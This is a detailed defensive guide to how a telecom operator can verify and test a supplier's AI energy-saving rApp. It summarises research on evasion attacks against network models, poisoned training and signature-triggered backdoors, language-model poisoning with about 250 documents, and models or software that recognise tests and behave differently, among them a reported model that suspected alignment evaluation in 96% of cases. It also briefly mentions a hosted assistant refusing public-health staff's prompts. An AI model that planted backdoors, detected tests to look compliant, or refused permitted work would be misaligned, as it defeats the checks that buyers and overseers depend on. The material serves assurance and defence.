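*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for protecting the most advanced AI models against the world's most capable intelligence agencies. It calls for AI processors to have their own hardware identity, protected keys and attestation. It notes that code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depends on a secure enclave in the computer's main processor, and that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks. Most operators don't need that level of protection, but physical attacks are a concern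 if their servers are in a data centre that other companies can enter. The rApp's small forecasting model could probably run on an ordinary processor with attestation, which would avoid some of these limitations.

### What an operator can verify in a hosted service

An operator that uses a hosted rApp has no model file to hash. The certificate on the connection shows that the operator has reached the supplier's server, but not which model is making the decisions.

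The supplier can instead send a signed hash of each new model before using it. A laboratory that later visits the supplier can check the stored model against that hash, which stops the supplier from preparing a cleaner model for the visit. To show that the service runs that model, the supplier would need to offer attestation and let the operator check it directly.

The operator can also keep a fixed set of traffic reports and send them to the service regularly. If the answers differ from earlier ones, something has changed, possibly because of a silent update. Getting the same answers is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because a new model might differ only on reports outside the set.

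*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another using only their answers. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, then counts how often both choose the same next word or word fragment. The tester also compares the suspect with unrelated models to see how much agreement is normal. For example, if the hosted assistant agreed with a public model on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with each unrelated model on at most 350, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

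On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. An operator that tests mostly honest suppliers should expect more of its positive results to be false alarms, because there will be fewer real cases to find. Nikolić and colleagues mainly studied suppliers that weren't trying to evade the test. Detection could be harder if a supplier deliberately altered the assistant's answers or heavily retrained the model.

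The test wouldn't work the same way for the forecasting model, which returns numbers instead of words. Two good models trained on similar traffic would often make similar forecasts even if neither came from the other. The operator would need access to the supplier's training records to find out which data or base model the supplier used for a hosted forecast.

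## How can an operator test whether the model behaves as the supplier claims?

A matching hash shows that the operator has the same model as the laboratory, but that model can still switch off the wrong cells. The operator has to run the model to find out how it behaves. The table starts with the cheapest tests, so that a poor model fails before the operator has spent much on it.

| Stage | What the operator does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
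|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat | Rerun a random sample of the supplier's tests | Misreported results, a wrong version or setting | Anything the supplier's tests left out |
| 2. New data | Replay the operator's own traffic records, which the supplier has never seen | Poor forecasts for this network | Events that the records don't contain |
| 3. Rare and malformed inputs | Replay storms and power cuts, remove or corrupt reports | Crashes and unsafe reactions | Situations nobody thought of |
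| 4. Manipulated measurements | Change reports the way an attacker would | How small a change can switch off an essential cell | Cleverer attacks |
| 5. Backdoor search | Look for triggers and signs of tampering | Known kinds of backdoor | Well-hidden backdoors |
| 6. Shadow running | Send the rApp live data but block its commands | Problems with live data, natural triggers | How the network would react to its commands |

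### What counts as a wrong decision

The supplier claims that the rApp never switches off a cell that people need, so the operator has to define "need". Its radio planners might count a decision as wrong if it would leave any phone without a usable signal or push a neighbouring cell above 80% load. They should write this rule down before testing, because it is tempting to excuse wrong decisions after seeing the results.

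The operator can apply this rule to old records. While a cell is on, its base station counts the phones using it, and those phones report how well they receive neighbouring cells. Planners can use this data to estimate who would have lost service if the cell had been off. They can't make this estimate for nights when the cell was off, so the best records come from before the operator used any energy-saving software.

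Running a small forecasting model on a year of records takes little effort. Most of the work is in judging its decisions, especially where the operator has poor coverage data.

### Repeating the supplier's tests and using new data

Suppose the supplier reports an average forecasting error of 3.1 percentage points over 200 nights. The operator picks 20 of those nights at random, obtains the traffic records, runs the delivered model on them and compares the results with the supplier's. If the supplier misreported 20 of the 200 nights, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a different setting, but the supplier should be able to explain it. If everything matches, the supplier probably reported its results honestly, but the 200 nights may not be representative because the supplier chose them.

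The operator's own records are a harder test if the supplier has never seen them. A model can memorise details of its training data and forecast the nights in that data much better than new ones. An operator that gives the supplier two years of records for training should keep back several months, including part of a winter. If the supplier learns the score after every retraining, it may gradually tune the model to those months too, so the operator needs fresh records from time to time.

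An average error can hide large errors in the cells that matter most. If the error is 3 points in 9,800 cells and 15 points in 200 remote ones, the average is 3.24 points, which is still close to the supplier's figure. The operator should also compare the model with a forecast that repeats the load from the same time last week. If the neural network is barely more accurate, a simple model would be almost as useful and easier to check.

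### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the operator checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If the rApp's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which for large n is roughly

p = 3/n.

So a model that makes no errors in 3,000 test decisions could still have an error rate of 0.1%, or 960 wrong decisions a day. The table applies the same formula to other sample sizes. Its last column gives the chance that the test includes a trigger that appears in one input per million.

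| Clean, independent decisions | 95% upper bound on error rate | Wrong decisions a day at that rate | Chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,600 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 960 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 96 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 29 | 9.5% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 95% |

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions about one cell tend to be right or wrong together because its terrain and neighbours stay the same. Suppose the 3,000 decisions consist of 100 from each of 30 cells, and the correlation between decisions about the same cell is 0.1. They are then worth only

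3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent decisions. The upper bound rises to about 1.1%, which is more than 10,000 wrong decisions a day. Testing the same 30 cells for longer barely helps, because at this correlation they can never be worth more than 300 independent decisions. The operator would do much better to take one decision from each of 3,000 cells, spread over many nights.

A random sample may also include very few of the decisions that matter. If 200 of the 10,000 cells each provide the only coverage in some area, about 60 of the 3,000 sampled decisions will concern them. Even if the test finds no errors in those 60, the error rate for these cells could still be as high as about 5%. The operator can instead replay a whole year of decisions for all 200 cells, around 7 million, and use a program to check them against the planners' rule.

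No realistic test can prove that the rApp never makes a mistake. Even to show with 95% confidence that it makes less than one mistake a year on average, the operator would need over a billion independent, error-free decisions, which is about three years of decisions for the whole network.

### Rare events and faulty reports

Statistics help even less with rare events. If the rApp correctly handles all ten severe storms in the operator's records, it could still fail in about one storm in four. The operator should use these tests to look for failures, and add simulated storms, power cuts and football finals to the ones it has on record.

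Ordinary data faults deserve as much attention. A base station that loses its connection sends no load reports, and poorly written software may record the missing values as zero. The rApp would then treat the cell as empty and switch it off, possibly during an emergency. The operator can delete reports, delay them, send them twice or replay data from the night the clocks change, and check that the rApp leaves cells on when it lacks reliable data. The rApp also needs testing on new cells with no traffic history.

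Some tests work even when nobody knows the correct forecast. If the tester raises a cell's recent load and changes nothing else, the rApp should not become more likely to switch that cell off. Listing the neighbouring cells in a different order should not change the decision. A program can run thousands of these comparisons without a radio planner judging each one.

### Attacks that change the measurements

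The published experiment closest to the example is by Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. They attacked a small neural network that switches capacity cells on and off, using load readings taken every 15 minutes for 40 days from a real city network. The attacker couldn't see the model, but could read its inputs and decisions and alter the load readings. Another application on the same platform could do this if the operator had given it too many privileges.

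The attacker trained a copy of the model to imitate its decisions, then used the copy to calculate one fixed pattern of changes that would work on many load reports. With the largest changes tested, the pattern from the best copy forced the attacker's chosen decision in 68.8% of attempts and some wrong decision in 90.0%. An attacker with full access to the model achieved 78.6% and 95.3%, so keeping the model secret gave fairly little protection. Calculating a separate change for each report took almost 30 minutes for 500 reports, but the attacker could apply the fixed pattern instantly to thousands of cells.

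The attack's success depended heavily on the size of the changes. When Gajjar and colleagues limited them to a tenth of the maximum, attacks using the same copy forced the chosen decision in only 1.2% of attempts and some wrong decision in 7.5%. Large changes are also easier to notice. In a successful attack on a network emulator, the attacker switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, and download speeds dropped sharply.

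Adversarial training, a common defence, adds manipulated reports labelled with the correct answers to the training data. It made the attack harder but didn't stop it, even though the defenders had prepared their examples with the same kind of copied model the attacker used. The survey *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that adversarial training can fit a model too closely to known attacks and leave it less able to resist new ones. An operator should therefore ask which attacks the supplier trained against, and test with different ones.

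Attackers can also falsify reports at the source. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a malicious cell altered its own measurements to mislead an xApp that steers traffic, and drew 248.5% more users than it should have. A neural network trained to monitor cells' reports identified the malicious activity with 99.2% accuracy. If the detector were wrong about the other 0.8% of the rApp's 960,000 daily cell reports, it would still make 7,680 mistakes a day. Most would be false alarms, since attacks are presumably rare. The operator could reduce these by acting only when the detector flags a cell several times in a row.

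To run their own test, the operator's engineers should first decide how far an attacker could plausibly move a reading unnoticed, perhaps five percentage points. They can then search for changes within that limit that cause the model to switch off essential cells. Finding one disproves the supplier's claim about how the model behaves under attack. If they find none, a better attacker may still succeed, particularly if the testers had no access to the model's weights.

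### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks above exploit unintended weaknesses. In a backdoor attack, the attacker deliberately makes the model respond to a trigger, usually by poisoning (tampering with) its training.

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) poisoned applications that divide radio capacity between network slices, which are virtual networks sharing the same equipment. The models learned by trial and reward. The researchers inserted a trigger into some of the training measurements and changed the rewards so that the models learned to make a harmful decision when the trigger appeared. The trigger could combine several measurements, so no single value had to look strange. The most successful method worked more than 90% of the time. In a live test on Colosseum, a large network emulator, the poisoned applications reduced users' data rates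 by 87% on average.

To activate such a backdoor, the attacker must also tamper with live measurements, unless the trigger occurs naturally. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) argues that triggers found in a model's natural data are the more serious threat. A trigger present in one input per million has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100,000 random tests, but the rApp makes 960,000 decisions a day, so it would appear in the live network about once a day.

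Surprisingly little poisoned data may be enough to plant unwanted behaviour in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

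The result applies most directly to the rApp's assistant, whose base model was probably trained on public web pages that anyone could have written. A random sample of 10,000 documents would almost always miss 250 poisoned ones among 100 million. The experiment used a simple, harmless behaviour and didn't cover forecasting models, so it doesn't show that 250 traffic records would poison the forecast. But a supplier's assurance that "99.99% of the data is clean" offers little reassurance, because 250 documents in 100 million is far less than the remaining 0.01%.

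An operator that has checked the training data and found it clean still needs to test the delivered model. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas, Caron and colleagues, describes backdoors that an attacker adds to one component of a model or inserts after training.

### Why some backdoors may be impossible to find

Better detectors can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient detector can find, provided certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

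One type of backdoor works against testers who can only query a model. The attacker takes an honest model and adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If the last digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer; otherwise, it answers normally. The attacker has the private key and can adjust the last digits of any input, but a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input that gives a different answer. Seeing the attacker use the backdoor once doesn't help the tester trigger it on a new input.

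Another method of tampering is hard to detect even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers that training uses. Distinguishing the resulting model from an untampered one would require solving a hard mathematical problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, so the proof may not cover the rApp's neural network.

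*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to a large class of deeper networks. In its construction, the weights of honest and backdoored models are so statistically similar that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. This gives the attacker less control than being able to choose any output, but it could still be dangerous in an rApp if data from a busy evening produced the same forecast as data from a quiet night.

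Some backdoors may still be detectable despite these proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that existing statistical methods would often detect poisoned training data. Such methods may well catch a careless attacker, but a skilled supplier that wants to deceive its customer may leave no traces.

The proofs also depend on unproven assumptions. The signature method assumes that attackers can't forge signatures. The method for single-layer networks assumes that it is hard to find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph. Known fast methods find such a group only if it contains at least about √n of the graph's n points. The other method for open models assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

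In August 2026, the computer scientist Daniel Simon challenged the lattice assumption by publishing a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers proved within days that the algorithm couldn't work. Simon revised the draft in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their result, so the assumption still stands. Even a correct version would help only testers with a powerful quantum computer, and it wouldn't affect signatures based on other mathematics.

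### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. For backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training, the operator could choose those numbers and have the supplier prove that it used them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this verified training, but note that it is much harder if the supplier also designs the model. Verified training also does not remove poisoned training data.

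Lightly retraining the delivered model is less reliable, because research has shown that signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input, or rounding it, may destroy a trigger. Rounding every load reading to the nearest 5% would ruin a signature hidden in the last digit. But an attacker who expects rounding can use larger changes, and too much noise makes the forecasts useless.

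A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows how to remove backdoors when the quantity being predicted follows a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the true load is a weighted sum of past readings. The correct forecast f for a report x then satisfies

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any other set of readings r. The operator chooses r at random, asks the model for the two forecasts on the right and subtracts them. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x is very unlikely to work. Repeating this with different random readings and combining the answers reduces the effect of occasional errors. The method needs no access to the weights, but the model has to be accurate on random inputs that may look nothing like real traffic. If the load really followed such a simple pattern, the operator could also fit its own regression and do without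 the neural network.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical method for radio applications in *ORAN-DEFEND*. Their software learns from clean data how eight measurements, such as signal strength and data rate, normally vary together over 20 time steps. It then removes any part of a new report that doesn't fit those patterns before passing the report to the xApp. The xApp needs no retraining, and the operator doesn't have to see inside it.

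The tests covered four kinds of backdoor. When the trigger lay outside the normal patterns, the software restored all the lost performance in every case. When the attacker altered the measurements in ways that could overlap with normal variation, recovery fell to between 0% and 22% for three of the four, and the accompanying alarm did little better than guessing.

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal reports, did much better and recovered 94.7% to 100%. Another classifier separated clean and manipulated reports perfectly, but it needed labelled examples of the attack, which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have. Recovery also depends on having clean data. When Uddin and colleagues mixed 10% manipulated reports into the data used to learn the normal patterns, recovery from one backdoor fell from 99.9% to zero.

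The xApp in these tests chose between a normal action and one that was always harmful. The energy-saving rApp's decision is harder, because switching a cell off is sometimes right. A filter that makes every report look normal might remove a trigger, but it could also remove the first signs of an evacuation. The operator would have to repeat its tests of rare events with the filter in place.

### Inspecting a language model's internal features

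Testing outputs can't show why a model made a decision. Jiang and colleagues propose mechanistic auditing, which looks for the causes of a model's decisions in its internal activity. It works only on language models, so an operator can't use it on the rApp's forecasting model, but it might suit the assistant or an agent that changes network settings.

The auditor starts with a written rule from a 3GPP standard. For example, the network considers moving a phone to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is stronger by a set margin. If the margin is 3 decibels and the neighbour is 5 decibels stronger, the condition holds. A short program checks whether the condition holds in each of many test cases. The auditor then uses another neural network to divide the model's internal activity into features, and looks for those that are active when the condition holds and inactive when it doesn't.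 Finally, the auditor suppresses those features to see whether the model's answers change.

In the July 2026 case study, Jiang and colleagues used a small language model that answered questions about recorded LTE (4G) signalling. Suppressing 58 features linked to handovers, in which a phone moves between cells, cut accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0%. Accuracy on other questions fell by 8.5 percentage points. Suppressing 58 random features changed each figure by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the model's handover answers depended on the handover features.

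An auditor could use the same features to check decisions in a live network. If the model orders a handover when the condition for one holds, but the relevant features are inactive, it may have used a shortcut that will fail in other circumstances. The system could then raise an alarm or fall back on the standard procedure.

The method is still some way from being useful for buying decisions. The model answered only 59.2% of the test questions correctly, and the auditors found features for 12 of 15 concepts. Models that answered fewer than one question in ten correctly had a similar proportion of matching features, so finding the features doesn't show that a model is competent. An attacker who knows which features the auditor watches might also keep them active while the model's decisions depend on something else. A more basic obstacle for energy saving is that no standard specifies which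 cell a particular valley needs, whereas 3GPP has a precise rule for when to consider a handover.

### Models that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but the possibility that it will makes good behaviour in a laboratory weaker evidence of how it will behave in service. An operator testing a language-model agent should use real past faults and realistic account names, then compare the agent's behaviour in the laboratory with its logs from the live network.

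The program around the rApp's forecasting model could detect a laboratory from a server name or an unusually small number of cells and behave differently there, even though the model itself doesn't reason about whether it is under test. Volkswagen's diesel software detected emissions tests in a similar way. The operator can look for such checks in the code and vary the test environment.

### Running beside the live network

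In shadow running, the rApp receives the same live data as it would in normal service, which makes it harder for the rApp to detect a test. The platform records the rApp's commands but doesn't carry them out. Cells that the rApp would have switched off stay on, so the operator can see whether people were using them.

In 30 days, the rApp would make 28.8 million decisions across 10,000 cells. With the same correlation of 0.1 within each cell, these carry about as much information as 100,000 independent decisions. If all 28.8 million were correct, the upper bound would be about 29 wrong decisions a day. The real uncertainty is larger because all the cells share the same month's weather and holidays, so a trial in July would reveal little about how the rApp behaves during winter storms.

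A natural one-in-a-million trigger would also appear about 29 times in a month of live data. To notice it, the operator needs to check every decision automatically against its rule for essential cells, because a few dozen mistakes among millions would hardly affect the average.

Shadow running can't show how the network would respond to the rApp's commands. Suppose the rApp switches off a cell and its phones move to a neighbouring cell, which becomes overloaded. The rApp switches the first cell back on, detects that the load has fallen and switches that cell off again 15 minutes later. This cycle never appears while the platform blocks the commands, so the operator has to look for it in an emulator where the rApp's decisions affect the next set of measurements.

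## How much should an operator rely on the evidence, and when must it check again?

By now the operator has a signed declaration, a laboratory report, matching hashes and results from a month of shadow running. None of this proves that the rApp leaves every essential cell on, so the operator has to judge how likely the supplier's claim is to be false and how much damage a false claim would do.

### How evidence changes the odds

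Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. It implies that evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the operator initially estimates a 20% chance that the coverage claim is false. Out of 1,000 similar suppliers, 200 would then be making a false claim and 800 a true one. All 800 would sign a security declaration, and so would 190 (95%) of the other 200. Of the 990 that sign, 190 are making a false claim, so a signature lowers the chance only from 20% to about 19%.

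An independent test separates the two groups much better. If 95% of sound products pass and 30% of unsound ones do, 760 sound and 60 unsound products pass. A product that passes then has about a 7% chance (60/820) of being unsound. A fail changes the estimate more, because 140 of the 180 products that fail (78%) are unsound.

With odds instead of percentages, the calculation takes one line:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is false ÷ chance if it is true).

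A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.30/0.95 gives 0.079, which is again about 7%.

A second pass would lower the chance to 2.4%, but only if the two tests tend to miss different faults. If the second laboratory replays the same traffic records as the first, an unsound product that passed once will probably pass again, and the chance stays close to 7%.

How much a pass is worth also depends on how many tests the supplier commissioned. A supplier that can keep poor results private could try three laboratories and show the operator only a pass. If the laboratories' results were independent, an unsound product would get at least one pass 66% of the time, and the chance that the claim is false despite a pass would be 14%. The operator should therefore ask for the results of every test, including those the product failed.

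The 30% is the least supported number in this calculation, because nobody seems to have measured how often unsound rApps pass such tests. The operator can estimate it by planting faults in ten versions of the rApp and giving them to the testers. If three pass, 30% is a reasonable first guess. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar check for their auditing method, using models built to take a shortcut, so that the correct verdict is known in advance.

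### An assurance case for the coverage claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and to the doubts that remain. The operator first needs a claim that evidence can support, because no realistic test can prove that something will never happen.

The operator can split the coverage claim into two. The first is that the rApp can't switch off any of the 200 cells that provide the only coverage in their area. The second is that it makes no more than 30 wrong decisions a day about the other 9,800 cells, which is roughly what a clean month of shadow running could support. Both claims apply only to version 4.3 of the rApp, with its current settings, on this operator's network.

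| What has to be true | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of protected cells is complete | Coverage maps and phones' signal reports | New buildings, or a neighbouring mast that fails | A place without signal when an unlisted cell is off |
| The platform blocks commands to switch off protected cells | The operator sends a forbidden command for each of the 200 cells | Another account might change the same setting | One command that gets through |
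| The model seldom misjudges the other cells | Replayed records and shadow running | Severe storms, hidden triggers | More than 30 wrong decisions in a day |
| The rApp runs the model that the operator tested | Hashes, signature and attestation | The rApp might load another file later | A hash that doesn't match |
| The traffic reports are accurate | Tests with missing and falsified reports | A malicious cell that sends believable numbers | A busy cell that reports almost no load |

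The argument fails if any row fails. If each row independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 10%. The first row depends entirely on the operator's own records, so even an honest supplier can't make the claim safe by itself.

The last column has to be specific enough for an engineer on a night shift to recognise the problem, so "poor performance" would be too vague. Someone outside the project should fill it in, since the people who promised the energy savings have little reason to look for ways the argument could fail.

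### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

The operator can accept the rApp as delivered, accept it with limits, or refuse it. Accepting it as delivered is reasonable if an error would do little damage, as in a trial on a few dozen capacity cells. For a deployment on all 10,000 cells, a 7% chance of a false claim is a good reason to limit or refuse it.

Limits reduce how much the operator has to trust. If the platform rejects every command to switch off a protected cell, the operator no longer needs to trust the model, its training data or its updates for those cells. It still has to trust the platform and its own list of protected cells.

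A cap gives staff time to notice a problem. If the platform carries out at most 200 switch-offs in each 15-minute round, a hijacked rApp would need 49 rounds, or just over 12 hours, to switch off the other 9,800 cells. The operator also needs a cap for each district, because otherwise the rApp could make all 200 switch-offs in one town. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says of equipment in general that the risk from a supplier's mistakes grows with the scale of deployment.

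Manual reversion is a single command that blocks the rApp and switches every cell back on. It has to work without the supplier's help, and staff should practise using it.

All these limits should run on the control platform or in separate code that the rApp's supplier can't update. If they were part of the rApp, one bad update could remove them. If the platform blocks a command by mistake, a cell stays on and wastes only a little electricity.

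The operator should refuse the rApp if it fails an important test and the supplier can't explain why, or if the supplier rejects the access and update clauses the operator needs. It should also refuse if it can't enforce the limits, which is more likely with a model built into a base station. If the supplier sends a corrected version after a failure, the operator has to test it again as a new product.

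### What the limits cost

Limits reduce the energy savings and take work to maintain, so their cost is part of the total cost of ownership. The UK Code also advises operators to settle who pays for temporary protection when a supplier can't fix a vulnerability promptly.

The table gives invented figures for a three-year contract. It adds expected damage to the usual costs, assuming that a false claim would cost £20m without limits and £2m with them.

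| £m over three years | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity saved | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Licence | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Testing, including each retrained model | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Monitoring and limits | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Expected damage, at a 7% chance | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| **Net benefit** | **1.2** | **1.4** |

An operator that compared only licence fees and electricity savings would reject the limits. If it also relied on the declaration alone, the chance of a false claim would be 19% and the expected damage would be £3.8m. It would save £0.6m on testing but still expect to lose £0.6m overall.

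With the limits in place, testing the model lowers the expected damage by only about £0.24m, less than the testing costs. The operator could reasonably test each retrained model less thoroughly, but it would have to test the limits very carefully, because the £2m figure depends on them.

### When evidence expires

The operator should decide in advance which changes to the model, its settings or the network trigger which checks, so that nobody has to argue about it when an update is waiting.

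| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | Hash and all behaviour tests | Record the new hash, rerun the tests, compare decisions cell by cell, repeat shadow running |
| The supplier changes the assistant's base model | Origin, documentation and behaviour | Treat it as a new product, with new provenance checks and full tests |
| New program code or software libraries | Code review, scans and interface tests | Scan the package, repeat the interface tests, retest the limits |
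| A new switching threshold | Tests with the old threshold | Replay recent traffic and past storms with the new one |
| The operator adds, moves or closes cells | Protected list and coverage tests | Update the list, replay traffic for the surrounding area |
| Traffic patterns drift | Forecasting accuracy | Compare forecasts with actual load, then lower the cap or ask for retraining |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Attack tests and backdoor search | Try the attack on the current model |
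| The supplier reports a break-in | Spot checks and training records | Inspect the records again, compare stored datasets with their earlier hashes |

Drift is the easiest change to miss because nobody decides to make it. The operator can set a trigger for checking again, such as an average forecasting error above four percentage points for two weeks (the supplier reported 3.1). It should set a separate trigger for remote cells, because their errors barely affect the average.

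Evidence also weakens with time if the operator isn't monitoring the rApp. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance of an unnoticed change that makes the claim false. If the chance that the claim is false starts at 7%, it rises above the original 20% after eight months and reaches 27% after a year. Monitoring slows this loss of confidence, because each month without wrong decisions is new evidence for the claim.

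Some checks take a lot of work to repeat. For example, an update can invalidate the set of internal features that Jiang and colleagues use to audit a language model. Comparing the old and new models as a whole can't safely replace repeating the check, because the models can look very similar overall even if the few features that matter have changed.

The UK Code largely leaves the operator to decide when to check again. M10.53 applies five measures after an upgrade. They cover matters such as default passwords, secure settings and a yearly assessment of what would happen if the supplier stopped supporting the equipment, but they don't cover a model's behaviour. The operator should therefore write its own table of triggers for a new check into the contract.

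### Suppliers that keep control after delivery

A supplier that can't change a model after delivery may still decide what the operator runs next year, because it makes the updates. Two American courts considered this kind of control in 2026, in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded permission for all lawful uses and designated the company a supply-chain risk when it refused.

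On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

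Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was about intentional, deceptive acts such as sabotage, and that Congress hadn't meant it to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had decided a parallel case in Anthropic's favour. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Department's systems. A new model has to replace the old one completely, and the Department and its cloud providers test each one before approving it. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation, then shifted to the risk of poisoned updates. The court noted that many other defence suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. It found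 no basis for suspecting Anthropic of this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

The courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that narrower definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

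Neither decision governs what a telecom operator buys, but both sides' arguments apply to the rApp. The majority was right that a buyer can't keep an old model forever. The operator could run version 4.3 for months, but its forecasts will get worse as traffic changes. Henderson's distinction is also useful, because an operator can find an open restriction by reading the contract but may never find a hidden function. The operator should look for terms that let the supplier suspend the service or forbid certain uses. It should also negotiate the right to keep each approved version for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

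Distrusting opaque models in general wouldn't help the operator choose a supplier, because a replacement would raise the same concern. Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

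### Hosted models that change without notice

The supplier of a hosted service keeps much more control and can change how the service behaves without changing the model. According to the California order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor requests in real time and sometimes intervene. In the version for national security users, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The court saw no sign of malice or negligence.

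A signed hash of a hosted model wouldn't reveal a change to safeguards like these. An operator that buys a hosted rApp should therefore ask for notice of any change to the service, including its filters, settings and instructions. The supplier should keep the old version available for a few weeks so that the operator can compare it with the new one.

The operator also needs a plan for changes that the supplier doesn't announce. If the service's answers to the operator's fixed set of test reports change unexpectedly, the platform can stop carrying out commands and leave the cells on until an engineer has investigated. But a supplier could recognise the test reports if they never changed, so the operator should replace some of them regularly.

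If the supplier won't agree to any of this, a successful test shows only how the service behaved on the day of the test. The operator should then set limits that would be safe even with an untested model.

### Contract clauses that keep evidence current

The UK Code has several measures for when something goes wrong. Suppose the rApp's supplier discovers on 1 March that an intruder has altered its training data.

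Under M10.11, the contract must require the supplier to tell the operator about an incident within 48 hours, in this case by 3 March. This applies to incidents in the supplier's development or corporate network, even if nobody has attacked the operator. The operator can then return to a model that the supplier trained before the intrusion, or leave every cell on. M10.12 requires the supplier to support the operator's investigation, which for an AI component should include access to the training records.

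Under M10.13, the supplier has 30 days to find and report the root cause, and must correct the failings it finds. If it can't correct them quickly, the operator is to work with it on temporary protection under M10.14. Under M10.15, the contract should include a clause that lets the operator leave without penalty if the supplier doesn't resolve the problem within a reasonable time.

As part of the "sustain" stage of the Vendor Security Assessment, M10.45 requires the operator to record suppliers' failures to meet their security obligations. The operator can use this record, instead of a guess, to set the starting probability in the Bayes calculation. If it has checked 20 of a supplier's claims and found four false, 20% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next claim is false.

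These measures do not fully suit AI. The 48 hours start when the supplier becomes aware of the incident, so a supplier that never checks its training data may never have anything to report. Its staff may also treat a cell that was wrongly switched off as a quality problem rather than a security incident. The contract should say that poisoned data, an unapproved model and the loss of an essential cell all count as security incidents. It should also replace "reasonable" with a number of days.

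An exit clause is useful only if the operator can manage without the supplier. The 2022 regulations require a written plan for ending supplier contracts safely, and another for keeping the network running if a supplier stops delivering. For the rApp, the second plan can be as simple as leaving all cells on. An operator that relied on an AI component to route traffic would need a much more detailed plan.

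### Learning from other operators' incidents

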